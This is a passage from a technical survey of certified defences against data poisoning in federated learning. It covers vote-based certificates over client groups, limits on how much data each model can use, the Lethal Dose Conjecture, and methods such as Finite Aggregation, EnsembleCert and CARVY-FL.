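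Each of the N sampled models predicts y with probability p(y), so the number of votes for y follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper-Pearson method, published in 1934, turns the observed count c into a lower bound on p(y). The bound is the value of p(y) at which c or more votes would occur with probability α, the chance of error the operator accepts. It equals the α-quantile of a beta distribution with parameters c and N − c + 1.

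The chance that all N models vote for y is p(y)^N. When the vote is unanimous, setting this equal to α gives a lower bound of α^(1/N) on p(y). With 500 models and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.986. All other labels together then have a probability of at most 0.014, so the gap is at least 0.973. This is more than 0.955, so the vote still tolerates six malicious clients. With 100 models, the bound is 0.933 and the gap is at least 0.867, which is enough to tolerate only five.

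Assigning all the remaining probability to the runner-up underestimates the gap between the top two labels when several labels share the other votes. Suppose 300 of 500 models predict "car", 100 "bird" and 100 "truck". If these vote shares were the exact probabilities, the gap would be 0.4 and the prediction would tolerate two malicious clients. But the lower bound for "car" is about 0.53, so the method assumes that "bird" could have a probability of 0.47 and cannot certify the prediction against even one malicious client. Jia and colleagues bound each label's probability separately, which gives a gap of about 0.24 here and tolerates one malicious client. Their method divides the permitted error among the labels, so each bound is a little looser.

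If the lower bound for the leading label does not exceed the upper bound for the runner-up, the method abstains. Certified accuracy counts an abstention as a failure even when no client is malicious. CA(0) can therefore be lower than the accuracy of the same models in an ordinary vote.

### What a probabilistic certificate guarantees

The server uses the same N models for all test inputs, so one unlucky draw of groups could make many certificates wrong. Cao and colleagues therefore divide α by the number of test inputs, which limits the chance of any wrong certificate in the test set to at most α. With α = 0.001, on average at most one in 1,000 runs of the whole procedure would produce any wrong certificates.

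With 10,000 test images, this stricter requirement allows each bound to fail with a probability of at most one in ten million. In the example with 100 clients, a unanimous vote of 500 models then tolerates five malicious clients instead of six, and tolerating six requires 715 models.

The only remaining uncertainty comes from the draw of the groups. If the estimate is correct, the guarantee covers every attack by k clients. Jia and colleagues also allow the base algorithm to make random choices, because these become part of the label probability. Bagging therefore does not need the fixed seeds that a deterministic vote depends on.

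However, the theorem compares votes over all possible groups, while the server has only N models. An attacker who sees the draw before choosing which clients to compromise can pick those in the most groups, so the N votes are no longer a fair sample of the full vote. The draw must therefore be independent of which clients are malicious, which is hard to ensure if clients can see their group assignments and an attacker can compromise them later.

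### Random and disjoint groups at the same cost

Each client helps train rN/n group models on average. The next table shows the effect for 100 clients in groups of 10 when all models agree. The error of 0.001 applies to a single test input.

| Groups | Models each client helps to train | Malicious clients tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| All 17.3 trillion | 1.73 trillion | 6 |
| 500 random | 50 | 6 |
| 100 random | 10 | 5 |
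| 10 random | 1 | 0 |
| 10 disjoint | 1 | 5 or 4 |

With ten disjoint groups, a unanimous vote tolerates four or five malicious clients, depending on the tie rule. Random groups can tolerate six, but this requires at least 307 groups, so each client has to help train about 31 models instead of one. With ten random groups, the lower bound for a unanimous vote is only 0.501, so the method outputs a label but cannot certify it against even one malicious client.

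*FLCert* compares disjoint and random groups at equal overhead by giving each random group n/N clients. On both versions of MNIST and on Reddit, where N was 500, disjoint groups had higher certified accuracy when few clients were malicious, but random groups did better when many were.

According to the formulas, the better grouping depends on how many models agree. The MNIST experiment had 1,000 clients and 500 models, so each group had two clients. Suppose 300 models predict the correct digit and 200 predict the same wrong one. Disjoint groups certify this prediction against 50 malicious clients, or 49 if the wrong digit wins ties. With random groups, the method abstains because it needs about 310 votes to output any label when the allowed error probability is divided among 10,000 test images. If all 500 models agree, random groups tolerate 270 malicious clients and disjoint groups tolerate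 250.

On CIFAR-10 and the activity data, random groups could not certify any prediction against even one malicious client. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the small number of models, 20 and 15 respectively. If the error is divided among 10,000 test images, even a unanimous vote of 20 models has a lower bound of only 0.45, which is too low to output a label.

The activity data has only 30 clients, so the server can also train a model on each of the 435 possible pairs. Cao and colleagues did this in 2021, which removed the need for an estimate and made the certificate deterministic. Some predictions then tolerated eight malicious clients, one more than is possible with 15 disjoint pairs. However, each client had to help train 29 models instead of one, which might be acceptable for a small consortium of hospitals.

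The main MNIST experiment used 500 random groups of 10 from 1,000 clients, so each client took part in five models on average. When the images were distributed evenly, certified accuracy was 88% against 20 malicious clients. It fell to zero at 61, the point at which the formula cannot certify even a unanimous vote. When each client's images came mostly from one class, certified accuracy was still 83% against 10 malicious clients.

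Increasing the number of models from 100 to 500 helped considerably, but increasing it further to 1,000 made little difference. The limit for a unanimous vote rises similarly, from 42 malicious clients with 100 models to 60 with 500 and 63 with 1,000. Training a model on every possible group would raise it only to 66.

### Other ways to draw at random

Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, derive the required gap for a whole family of random selection schemes. They study records, but the same formulas apply to clients. The gap must exceed 2 − 2q in every case, and only the share q of samples without a malicious client changes:

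- Without replacement, q = C(n − k, r) / C(n, r).
- With replacement, q = (1 − k/n)^r.
- If each client joins a group independently with probability r/n, q = (1 − r/n)^k.

For 100 clients, groups of 10 and six malicious clients, the required gaps are 0.955, 0.923 and 0.937. A unanimous vote therefore tolerates six malicious clients under all three schemes. Drawing with replacement has a slight advantage here, partly because a client drawn twice takes up two places, so the group can hold fewer different clients.

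The measured differences between the three sampling schemes were also small. Chen and colleagues used samples of about 10 images from a set of 13,007 images of the digits 1 and 7. Certified accuracy reached zero at 868 poisoned images when images were selected independently, 857 when they were drawn with replacement and 855 when they were drawn without replacement. Independent selection produces samples of different sizes, but only a few were too small to train a useful model. On full MNIST and CIFAR-10, the three schemes performed almost identically.

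Knowing that some records were clean made more difference. Chen and colleagues assumed such knowledge, added these records to every sample, and drew only the rest of the sample at random. Certified accuracy rose at every number of poisoned records, with the largest gains for small samples. In a consortium, clients that everyone trusts could join every group in the same way, and n would then count only the other clients.

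With random selection, the number of groups each client can affect depends on chance. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) replaces the random draw with a hash that controls how many groups each record can affect.

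## How much data each model can use under a vote

However the server groups clients, a majority vote limits the size of the groups, because a malicious client may control every model it helps to train. To tolerate more malicious clients, the server must use each client in a smaller share of the models, so each model is trained on data from a smaller share of the clients. That share of clients, r/n, is the data utilisation ratio. If all clients hold the same number of records, it is also the share of all the data used to train each model.

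### The limit for separate groups

When each client belongs to one group, k malicious clients can take over k models. The remaining models must outnumber them if the original label is to win under any tie rule, so the server needs at least k + 1 honest models and 2k + 1 in total. Dividing n clients among at least 2k + 1 groups leaves an average group with at most n/(2k + 1) of them:

r/n ≤ 1/(2k + 1).

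Without a favourable tie-breaking rule, each model can use at most a third of the data when the vote must protect against one malicious client, and less than 5% when it must protect against ten. A favourable rule requires one fewer group.

These figures assume a unanimous vote. If the leading label is ahead by only 60% of the votes, the server needs at least 2k/0.6 groups. Tolerating five malicious clients then takes 17 groups instead of 11, and the ratio falls from 9% to 6%.

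### The limit for overlapping groups

Groups can be larger if they share clients. The following derivation is our own, and it holds for any N groups of r clients, whether the server draws them at random or designs them.

Take one group. Of the C(n, k) possible sets of k malicious clients, C(n − r, k) contain nobody from this group. Their share of all the sets is

C(n − r, k) / C(n, k) = C(n − k, r) / C(n, r) = q,

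the same q as in the certificate for random groups. It is equal for every group, because all groups have r clients. Averaged over all possible sets of k clients, the attackers therefore reach a share 1 − q of the models. At least one set must reach the average or more, so some k clients can always corrupt at least 1 − q of the models.

In the worst case, all of these models vote for the same rival. If they make up half of the total, the rival at least ties, even when every other model votes for the original label. The server therefore needs 1 − q < 1/2. For a large number of clients, q is close to (1 − r/n)^k, and the condition becomes

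r/n < 1 − 2^(−1/k).

| Malicious clients tolerated | Fewest separate groups | Largest r/n, separate groups | Largest r/n, overlapping groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 11 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 21 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

Overlap therefore lets each model use between 39% and 50% more data. As k grows, the limit approaches 0.5/k without overlap and 0.69/k with overlap, so the ratio falls in inverse proportion to k in both cases.

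A vote over all possible groups reaches the limit because every set of k clients corrupts the same number of models. So the earlier figure of six malicious clients, for 100 clients in groups of 10, is the maximum for any choice of groups of that size.

Larger groups require the server to train more models. To tolerate one malicious client, the server can divide the clients into five equal blocks, arrange the blocks in a ring and train a model on each pair of neighbouring blocks. Each of the five models then uses 40% of the data, and a malicious client can affect only two of them. With an odd number N of models, each model in this kind of ring can use at most (N − 1)/(2N) of the data, so reaching 49% takes 51 models, and each client has to help train 25 of them.

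When the vote must tolerate two malicious clients, the number of models needed rises faster as each model's share of the data grows. Five separate groups give each model 20% of the data. Training one model on every pair of eight blocks gives each 25% but takes 28 models, and training one on every triple of eleven blocks gives each 27% but takes 165. Better designs may need fewer models.

Both limits assume that the server only counts votes and that one malicious client is enough to take over a model. Codes that also use the pattern of disagreement among the votes can exceed the limit for vote counting. The second assumption fails whenever a model can be trained on some poisoned data without changing its answer.

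### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjecture that a task which needs a lot of clean data can tolerate only a little poison, whatever the defence. If they are right, the gain would be small even if a different kind of defence could let every model use most of the data.

The formal statement concerns a single input x whose most likely label is y. Let m be the smallest number of clean records from which some learner predicts y with at least a fixed probability. According to the conjecture, for any learner trained on D records, an attacker who knows the clean data distribution can reduce the chance of predicting y to that of a random guess or lower by adding and removing, on average, at most a constant times D/m records.

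If the best learner needs 500 images to recognise a certain kind of car, a training set of 50,000 images would tolerate about 100 poisoned ones, up to a constant factor. Intuitively, with that many poisoned images, a random sample of 500 would contain about one, so a sample of the size the learner needs would no longer be reliably clean.

Wang and colleagues prove this relationship for two artificial tasks. In one, "bijection uncovering", each class has exactly one possible input, and the learner only has to match labels to inputs. The number of records it needs is proportional to the number of classes, c. An attacker can swap the labels of two classes by changing a share of the data proportional to 1/c. The poisoned data then looks exactly like clean data from a task in which those two labels are switched, so a learner that treats all labels alike and has no answers built in cannot tell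 the difference.

In "instance memorisation", the inputs have nothing in common, so knowing the label of one doesn't help predict the labels of the others. The amount of data needed is proportional to the number of inputs, and the share that an attacker must poison is again the inverse of that amount. The two tasks are meant as extremes, one in which classes are perfectly separated and one in which nothing generalises.

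The paper also covers classes that form round Gaussian clouds with unknown centres. An input almost midway between two centres takes more data to classify correctly and less poison to misclassify. For these classes, Wang and colleagues prove only a lower bound on the data needed and an upper bound on the lethal dose. The two bounds are inversely proportional, but if the task needs much more data than the lower bound, the conjecture predicts a lethal dose smaller than the upper bound.

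An example of our own suggests that this gap matters. Suppose every training record shows the same blurred picture, which 51% of honest annotators label "car" and 49% label "bird". A learner that takes the majority needs about 4,100 labels to answer "car" with 90% probability, and no learner that treats the two labels alike needs fewer. With a million records, the lethal dose under the conjecture is about 240 changes, times a constant. But "car" leads by about 20,000 labels, so an attacker has to add or remove roughly that many records to overturn the majority. The discrepancy grows without limit as the split approaches 50:50, so no single constant works for every split. The formal statement therefore seems to need a condition on label noise.

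*What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) still treats the statement as a conjecture and counts only the two artificial tasks as rigorously proved. It also objects that the lethal dose applies to one chosen test input, whereas an attacker who wants to reduce overall accuracy must use the same poison for all test inputs. Adding up the separate doses may overestimate what such an attack can do, because there may be no single set of poisoned records that works on every input.

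### What the conjecture implies for partitioning

Where the conjecture holds, splitting the data and voting is close to the best possible defence. Splitting D records into parts of m and training a model on each part gives D/m models. If these models are accurate enough for the correct label to lead by a fixed share of the votes, the vote tolerates a number of changes proportional to D/m, which is also the conjectured maximum. Another defence could improve on this only by a constant factor, though a factor of two or three would still be useful in practice.

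Wang and colleagues conclude that a better way to strengthen the vote is to find learners that need less data. They tested this on Levine and Feizi's hash-partitioned vote by replacing its simple image augmentation with AutoAugment, a published set of random image transformations. On CIFAR-10, each model needed half as many images for about the same accuracy, so the data could be split into twice as many parts. The vote then tolerated roughly twice as many changes at similar certified accuracy. On the GTSRB traffic signs, each model needed a quarter to a third as many images, and the number of tolerated changes more than tripled. The models also trained for longer, making 600 to 1,000 passes over their data instead of 200.

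They applied the same reasoning in reverse to a nearest-neighbour defence that had tolerated far more poison on CIFAR-10 than the partitioned vote, though its accuracy was low. If partitioning is nearly optimal, that defence's advantage must come from a learner that needs less data. They built such a learner, which compares images by the directions of their edges and abstains when no training image is close enough. With this learner, the partitioned vote was about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence.

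If the same rule held for clients, a system of n clients whose models each need r clients would tolerate on the order of n/r malicious ones, and both voting limits have this form. This is only an analogy, because the conjecture assumes that all clean records come independently from one distribution, which non-IID clients violate, and it measures the attack in records rather than clients.

### Counting how much poison each model absorbs

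The certificate for a partitioned vote assumes that a single poisoned record in a model's training data lets the attacker control that model's vote, but a model trained on thousands of records may withstand dozens of poisoned ones. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) take this extra robustness into account for attackers who can change labels but not images.

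EnsembleCert first records, for each model and each class, the smallest number of labels an attacker must flip in that model's part of the data to make it predict that class. It then searches for the smallest combination of flips that overturns the vote. Suppose three models choose between "car" and "bird", all three predict "car", and changing their predictions takes 40, 50 and 60 flips. The ordinary certificate tolerates one flip. But the attacker has to change two models, which takes at least 90 flips, so the vote tolerates 89.

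With many models and classes, the number of combinations is very large. Mohgaonkar and colleagues simplify the search by checking only when some rival class overtakes the original winner. If a third class wins instead, the attacker has still succeeded. The search becomes a standard knapsack problem, which for each class takes time proportional to the square of the number of models.

The costs themselves come from a companion method, ScaLabelCert. It relies on the fact that an infinitely wide neural network behaves like a kernel method, which compares a test image with the training images using a fixed measure of similarity. Under strong enough regularisation, one such method, the support vector machine, gives every training record the same coefficient, whatever its label. With labels of +1 and −1, the prediction is then simply the sign of

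y₁Q₁ + y₂Q₂ + … ,

where Qᵢ is the similarity between the test image and training image i. Suppose five records contribute 5, 3, 2, 1 and −1, for a total of 10. Flipping a label reverses its contribution. Flipping the record that contributes 5 brings the total to 0, and also flipping the one that contributes 3 brings it to −6 and changes the answer. Taking the largest contributions first is always the cheapest attack, so the certificate for such a model is exact: one flip is safe and two are not.

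The results contradict the usual preference for splitting the data into many small parts. The table shows the median number of label flips that correctly classified test images tolerate under strongly regularised kernel regression, a related method.

| Dataset | Parts | Share of the data per model (%) | Median flips tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10 | 219 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 173 |
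| MNIST | 12 | 8.3 | 356 |
| MNIST | 1,200 | 0.08 | 82 |

An ordinary vote of ten models can certify at most five label flips. To certify 219, it would need the data split into 439 parts, and each model would train on 0.23% of it. Knowing how the learner responds to each label raises the share of data each model can use about fortyfold in this setting.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues also trained a single support vector machine on all of CIFAR-10. It had some certified accuracy when 1,000 labels (2%) were flipped, whereas Levine and Feizi's partitioned vote had none beyond 500 flips. In several other comparisons, a single model trained on all the data also had higher certified accuracy than a vote of the same kind of model.

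The advantage depends on regularisation. With weak regularisation on CIFAR-10, flipping a few labels could change a model even when its part of the data was large, and robustness rose almost in proportion to the number of parts. The results therefore show that partitioning can waste the robustness of learners that already average over many labels, but not that it is a mistake for every learner.

The certificates are also exact only for infinitely wide networks, and the error for a real network shrinks slowly as its width increases. The CIFAR-10 models were shallow and used features that a separate network had learned from the images without using labels. Using these features is safe only if nobody tampers with the images. Certification took between 5 seconds and nearly 2 minutes per CIFAR-10 image as the number of parts rose from 50 to 500. Kernel regression on a whole dataset took too much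 computation except for a small task with two digits.

Like Levine and Feizi's label-only vote, the method cannot protect collaborative learning as it stands. Applying the same idea there would require knowing how many malicious clients each group model can withstand. The knapsack step could combine these numbers, but ScaLabelCert does not compute them.

### Bounding one model trained on all the data

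Another way to use knowledge of the learner is to track its parameters during training. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) does this for a single model and an ordinary training algorithm. Its method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps an interval for each parameter that contains every value an allowed attack could have produced up to that point in training.

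Each parameter's interval starts as a single point, the initial value. For every batch, the method calculates the largest and smallest values each component of the average gradient could take, given all the parameter values still possible and the worst choice of poisoned records in the batch. It then uses these bounds to update both ends of the interval. Suppose a parameter lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the gradient between −0.2 and 0.4, and the learning rate is 0.5. The new lower end is 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the new upper end is 1.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.2.

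After training, the method checks a prediction against all the parameters within the intervals. If the lowest possible score for "car" is above the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed attack can change the answer. The server needs only one model, which has a data utilisation ratio of 1. The same calculation can allow for a small change to the test image, so unlike a vote alone, it can address robustness to poisoning and a trigger together.

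The attack limit applies to each batch separately, which allows more poisoned records in total than the same limit on the whole dataset. If the attacker can replace records with anything, the trainer has to clip each record's gradient, since otherwise one record could move the parameters arbitrarily far.

The intervals never become narrower. In the example, the width grows from 0.2 to 0.5 in one step, and wider parameter intervals lead to wider gradient intervals in the next step. The method also picks the worst poisoned records separately for each parameter, although a real attacker must use the same records for all of them. Useful guarantees therefore often require larger batches and fewer passes over the data than usual. The bounds weaken with depth and are especially loose for tasks with many classes.

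Sosnin and colleagues obtained their most useful classification results by fine-tuning. They trained a small network to separate normal from abnormal retinal scans, leaving out a rare condition called drusen. They then retrained only the last layer on batches of 6,000 scans, half of them drusen scans that an attacker might have poisoned. When the attacker could change only labels, the guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the original model up to about 600 wrong labels per batch, a fifth of the drusen scans. It fell faster when the attacker could also replace the images. Robustness to poisoning and pixel changes together was much harder to certify. Even without poisoning, allowing pixel changes of up to 0.009 brought certified accuracy below 50%.

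On MNIST with flipped labels, the partitioned vote was never worse than Abstract Gradient Training, though it used 3,000 models. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also found their own method clearly stronger on CIFAR-10, using a similar but not identical model. Abstract Gradient Training is attractive because it typically takes less than twice as much computation as normal training.

If 20 clients held equal amounts of data and each batch drew evenly from them, one malicious client would account for 5% of every batch. The retinal experiments covered attacks of up to 10%, so a guarantee against one such client may be possible for a two-class task. But those experiments started from a trusted network and changed only its last layer. Certifying a deep classifier trained from scratch among clients would be much harder.

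### Does learning from others always conflict with robustness?

Raynal and Troncoso (2024), in *On the Conflict between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning*, argue that a participant using robust aggregation can reliably reject harmful updates only if it already knows so much about the task that it has little to learn from the others. They call the improvement a participant could gain from everyone else's data its learning potential.

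Raynal and Troncoso divide robust aggregators into two families. One consists of distance-based rules, such as Krum or clipping, which accept an update if it lies close enough to a reference. For perfect protection, the accepted region must contain only harmless updates. Raynal and Troncoso argue that anyone who can define such a region could search it for good updates and train the model alone. If the region also contains harmful updates, an attacker can repeat small changes round after round until they add up to a backdoor, as Fenaux and colleagues described.

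The MNIST experiment had 20 participants, two of them malicious, who tried to force all the parameters to zero. The defence clipped each update to within a set distance of the recipient's own. With a distance of 0.5, the attackers made little progress in 50 rounds, but honest participants did not learn from one another either. With a distance of 5, honest participants learned quickly when there was no attack, but the attackers gained almost full control when there was one.

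Behaviour-based rules test an update on the participant's own data and reject it if the error rises too much. The test is reliable only if those data represent the whole task, and a participant with such data could also train a good model from them. Raynal and Troncoso tested such rules with ten honest participants, counting an update as harmful if it worsened the model on the full dataset. A participant with 10% of the MNIST training images accepted 32% of the harmful updates under one rule and 37% under another.

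A low error rate can be misleading. In a diabetes task where two of the ten participants were malicious, the attacked models predicted "no diabetes" for every patient, yet their 32% error rate matched the best result in the study that proposed the application.

The experiments are good evidence against the rules tested, but the theorem about distance is less general than it sounds, because it concerns perfect separation of good and bad updates. Its proof is also only a sketch. The theorem also doesn't address how the server gets the knowledge it needs to tell good updates from bad ones. A server that uses the median learns what a normal update looks like from the updates other participants send, assuming most of them are honest. It may be able to filter updates this way even if it can't train the model alone.

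Raynal and Troncoso do not discuss voting among separately trained models. Their theorems do not apply to it because a vote has no rule for accepting or rejecting updates, and the server does not need to identify the corrupt models. It needs only a limit on the number of malicious clients. If the groups use robust aggregation internally, Raynal and Troncoso's argument applies within each group, but the certificate already assumes that every group with a malicious client is corrupted.

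Voting has its own tradeoff between robustness and learning, which the two limits on r/n measure. A client in a group of r learns directly from only r − 1 others, however many take part. The final vote makes up for some of this loss because it combines models that together have used all the data, but it cannot recover a pattern that no single group has enough data to learn.

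## Designing the groups for a vote

For a given group size, vote margins can vary greatly depending on which clients the server groups together and how many models each client helps to train. Most work on such designs concerns training records, so each design also needs to be checked against attackers who control whole clients.

### Reusing small parts in several models

The certificate for separate groups assumes that every corrupted model would otherwise have voted for the leading label. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, instead count how many of those models would have done so. If each record helps to train several models, some of them will often vote for other labels already, so corrupting them does less damage.

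Finite Aggregation works in three steps:

1. A hash function sorts the training records into N small parts, numbered 0 to N − 1.
2. Part b goes to d different models, with the numbers b + r₁, …, b + r_d, starting again at 0 after N − 1. A pseudo-random generator with a fixed seed chooses the offsets r₁, …, r_d once for all parts.
3. Each of the N models trains on the d parts it has received, and the models vote.

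Each model therefore uses a fraction d/N of the data. With d = 1, the method is the same as *Deep Partition Aggregation*. The ring of five blocks in the previous section has N = 5 and d = 2.

Let y be the leading label and z a rival. A changed record can alter only the d models that use its part. If one of these models voted for y, switching it to z reduces the lead of y over z by two. If it voted for some third label, the switch reduces the lead by one, and if it already voted for z, the attacker gains nothing. Adding up these reductions over the d models gives w_b(z), the most damage that part b can do. An attacker who adds or removes e records reaches at most e parts, so y stays ahead of z if

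(sum of the e largest values of w_b(z)) ≤ v(y) − v(z) − t_z,

where v counts votes and t_z is 1 if z wins ties and 0 otherwise. The server has to check every rival, because the damage depends on which label the attacker promotes.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the gain with a picture of a cat. In the first case, six models trained on separate parts of the data give three votes to "cat" and one each to "dog", "deer" and "bird". One poisoned record can switch a vote from "cat" to "dog", tying them at two votes each. In the second case, the server uses 12 models and each part goes to two neighbouring models. The vote shares are the same, with six votes for "cat" and two for each other label, but no two neighbours both vote "cat". A poisoned record now reaches two models, but at most one of them voted "cat". At worst, "cat" falls to five votes and "dog" rises to four, so the prediction is still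 "cat".

If two neighbours had both voted "cat", one poisoned record could have produced a 4–4 tie, just as with separate parts. The method therefore helps only when the models disagree. In a unanimous vote, every part can do damage of 2d, so the certificate tolerates N/(2d) changes, the same number as for separate parts of the same size.

The table compares the two methods when each model uses the same share of the data and d is 32.

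| Dataset | Share of data per model | Records changed | Certified accuracy, separate parts (%) | Certified accuracy, Finite Aggregation (%) | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1/1,200 | 300 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 38,400 instead of 1,200 |
| GTSRB | 1/100 | 15 | 30.2 | 35.0 | 3,200 instead of 100 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/50 | 10 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 1,600 instead of 50 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1/50 | 20 | 19.4 | 19.9 | 1,600 instead of 50 |

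On CIFAR-10, the gain almost disappears at 20 changes, because only nearly unanimous votes can withstand that many. Without an attack, the accuracy of the individual models and of the vote hardly changed, so the improvement comes from counting the damage more precisely. On CIFAR-10, the more precise count raised the number of changes certified for 38% of test images, usually by one.

These gains are modest for 32 times as much training. Smaller values of d require less training but also help less, and with d = 8 and a share of 1/50, certified accuracy on GTSRB against 15 changes was slightly lower than with separate parts.

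As d grows, the design approaches the random scheme in which each record joins each group independently. But the assignment of parts to models is known exactly, so the server does not have to estimate any probabilities, and the certificate has no chance of error.

### Limiting how often a record appears

With random groups, some records appear in many more groups than others, and an attacker can target those records. Chen and colleagues trained 20 models on a bank-marketing dataset of about 35,000 records, with 5% of the records in each group. The average record is in one group, but a binomial calculation suggests that about ten records will be in six or more by chance. Two well-chosen records can therefore affect more than half of the models. In the experiment, certified accuracy was 32% when the attacker could make one change and zero when the attacker could make two.

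Hash bagging limits each record's influence by placing it in at most one group per hash function. A hash function first divides the records into groups of the desired size. If the server wants more groups than this provides, it divides the records again with another hash function. For example, one hash function can divide six records into two groups of three, so a third group requires a second hash function.

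On the bank data, one hash function was enough for all 20 groups. Certified accuracy rose to 78% for a budget of one change and 74% for two, and it was still 38% for five. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, hash bagging was about as accurate as random bagging when there was no attack.

Adding more hash functions did not improve robustness. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, the certificates were strongest when the groups covered the data exactly once, as in the plain partition. Each new hash function adds votes, but it also lets each record affect more votes. An attacker who can insert any record may choose one that falls into the group most useful to the attack under every hash function. Finite Aggregation limits this choice by fixing in advance which d models use each part.

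### Certifying a whole test set at once

Certifying each test image separately does not account for the fact that an attacker must use the same poison for all of them. Chen and colleagues give an example in which three models vote on three images, and each model is wrong about a different image. An attacker who can corrupt one model can overturn any single prediction by choosing one of the two models that are right about that image, so no prediction can be certified on its own. But whichever model the attacker corrupts, the image that model already got wrong keeps its two correct votes, so at least one prediction stays correct.

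For larger test sets, an integer programme, an optimisation problem whose variables must be whole numbers, can find the most damaging attack. Let a_g be 1 if the attacker corrupts model g and 0 otherwise. The programme maximises the number of test images whose label changes, subject to the a_g adding up to at most e over the groups from each hash function. Corrupted models can vote differently on each image, but the set of corrupted models stays the same. The number of test images whose labels do not change under this attack gives a collective certificate.

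The programme is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Chen and colleagues therefore split the test set into batches, find the worst attack on each, and add up the damage. The total still gives a valid guarantee because no attack on the whole test set can do more damage to a batch than the worst attack on that batch. If each batch contains one image, the method gives the ordinary certificate.

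On CIFAR-10 with 50 separate groups and ten records added or removed, the image-by-image method certified 47.1% accuracy. Solving for the whole test set gave 48.5%, and solving in batches gave 51.1%. Batches did better because the solver had a time limit of two seconds per image and could not finish the full problem. Batching required no additional models, and its improvement of four percentage points over the image-by-image method is about what Finite Aggregation achieved in a similar setting.

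However, a collective certificate does not identify which images are safe. Someone who receives a diagnosis from a shared medical model needs to know whether that diagnosis is reliable, and an attacker can direct the whole attack at a single patient's image. Only the image-by-image certificate gives a guarantee for an individual diagnosis.

### Mixing different kinds of clients

In a federated system, a group may have no data for some classes. Suppose 100 clients are split evenly into five types, and each type has images of only two digits (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on). A random group of five clients lacks a given type 32% of the time. With 20 groups, about six models will be trained without images of a given digit and are unlikely to recognise it. Even if the other 14 are right, the vote margin can be as small as 8, which certifies the prediction against only four malicious clients.

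*CARVY-FL* (2026) deals with this problem by putting clients of different types into the same group. The server does not know the types, so it infers them from the clients' updates:

1. Every client trains the same initial model for one epoch (one pass over its data) and sends the update to the server.
2. The server compresses the updates to 20 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which they vary most.
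3. X-means, a clustering method that also chooses the number of clusters, sorts the clients into inferred types.
4. The server shuffles each cluster and forms a group by taking one client from each. It repeats this until every client has a group, so the number of groups equals the size of the largest cluster.

Each group then trains its own model with SCAFFOLD, a version of federated learning that corrects for diverging updates from clients with non-IID data. The models vote as in FLCert-D.

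The experiments used the 100 clients and five types described above, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Each client had 50, 100, 200 or 500 training images, and the model was a small network with two convolutional layers. When the clustering succeeded, it produced 20 groups with one client of each type. The comparison method assigned clients to 20 groups by hashing their IDs and also trained with SCAFFOLD. The table shows the results for MNIST with 50 images per client, averaged over ten trials.

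| | *CARVY-FL* | Groups by hash |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without malicious clients (%) | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| Most malicious clients with certified accuracy above 80% | 5 | 2 |
| Above 60% | 9 | 3 |
| Above 40% | 9 | 4 |
| Above 20% | 9 | 5 |

The two methods are equally accurate without an attack, so the mixed groups mainly increase the margin. They also make the results more consistent. The standard deviation between trials stayed within about one percentage point for *CARVY-FL* but was about ten points for hashed groups with four malicious clients. The trends were the same with more images per client.

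Grouping similar clients together had the opposite effect. Each model could then recognize only two digits, and the vote was correct 26.7% of the time even without an attack.

On Fashion-MNIST, *CARVY-FL* again tolerated up to about twice as many malicious clients as hashed groups, but its results were sometimes less consistent. Its standard deviation was 15.0 points with 50 images per client and 13.3 with 500, compared with 8.5 and 9.0 for hashed groups. In each of these settings, X-means merged different types in one of the ten trials, and the server formed 25 groups instead of 20. The average group then had only four clients, too few to contain all five types. Certified accuracy was lower in these two trials than in the others but still higher than with hashed groups.

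In a separate comparison of group counts from 1 to 100, *CARVY-FL* performed best with 20 groups on both datasets. With 50 groups of two clients each, deliberate mixing did worse than hashing because no group could have more than four of the ten classes.

*CARVY-FL* also reports attacks with a backdoor triggered by a 3×3-pixel square, where malicious clients scaled their updates to take over their groups' models. With 500 images per client, six attackers had on average about 15% less success against *CARVY-FL* than against hashed groups on MNIST, and about 10% less on Fashion-MNIST. With eight attackers, the reductions were about 50% and 40%. But with 10 and 11 attackers, *CARVY-FL* did worse than hashed groups in some cases.

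This reversal is partly due to how the test placed the attackers. For *CARVY-FL*, the test spread them over as many groups as possible, so ten of them controlled half the models. Hashing put some attackers in the same group, so ten of them reached only 8.7 groups on average. The advantage of hashing is still real if clients cannot choose their IDs. In *CARVY-FL*, a malicious client can try to influence its placement through the update it sends.

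### When clients can influence the grouping

The certified accuracy of *CARVY-FL* depends on the same argument as FLCert-D, that k malicious clients can change at most k votes. This requires the groups without malicious clients to have the same members as they would without the attack. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition that an item's group may depend on trusted data and on the item itself, but not on any other item that an attacker may have poisoned.

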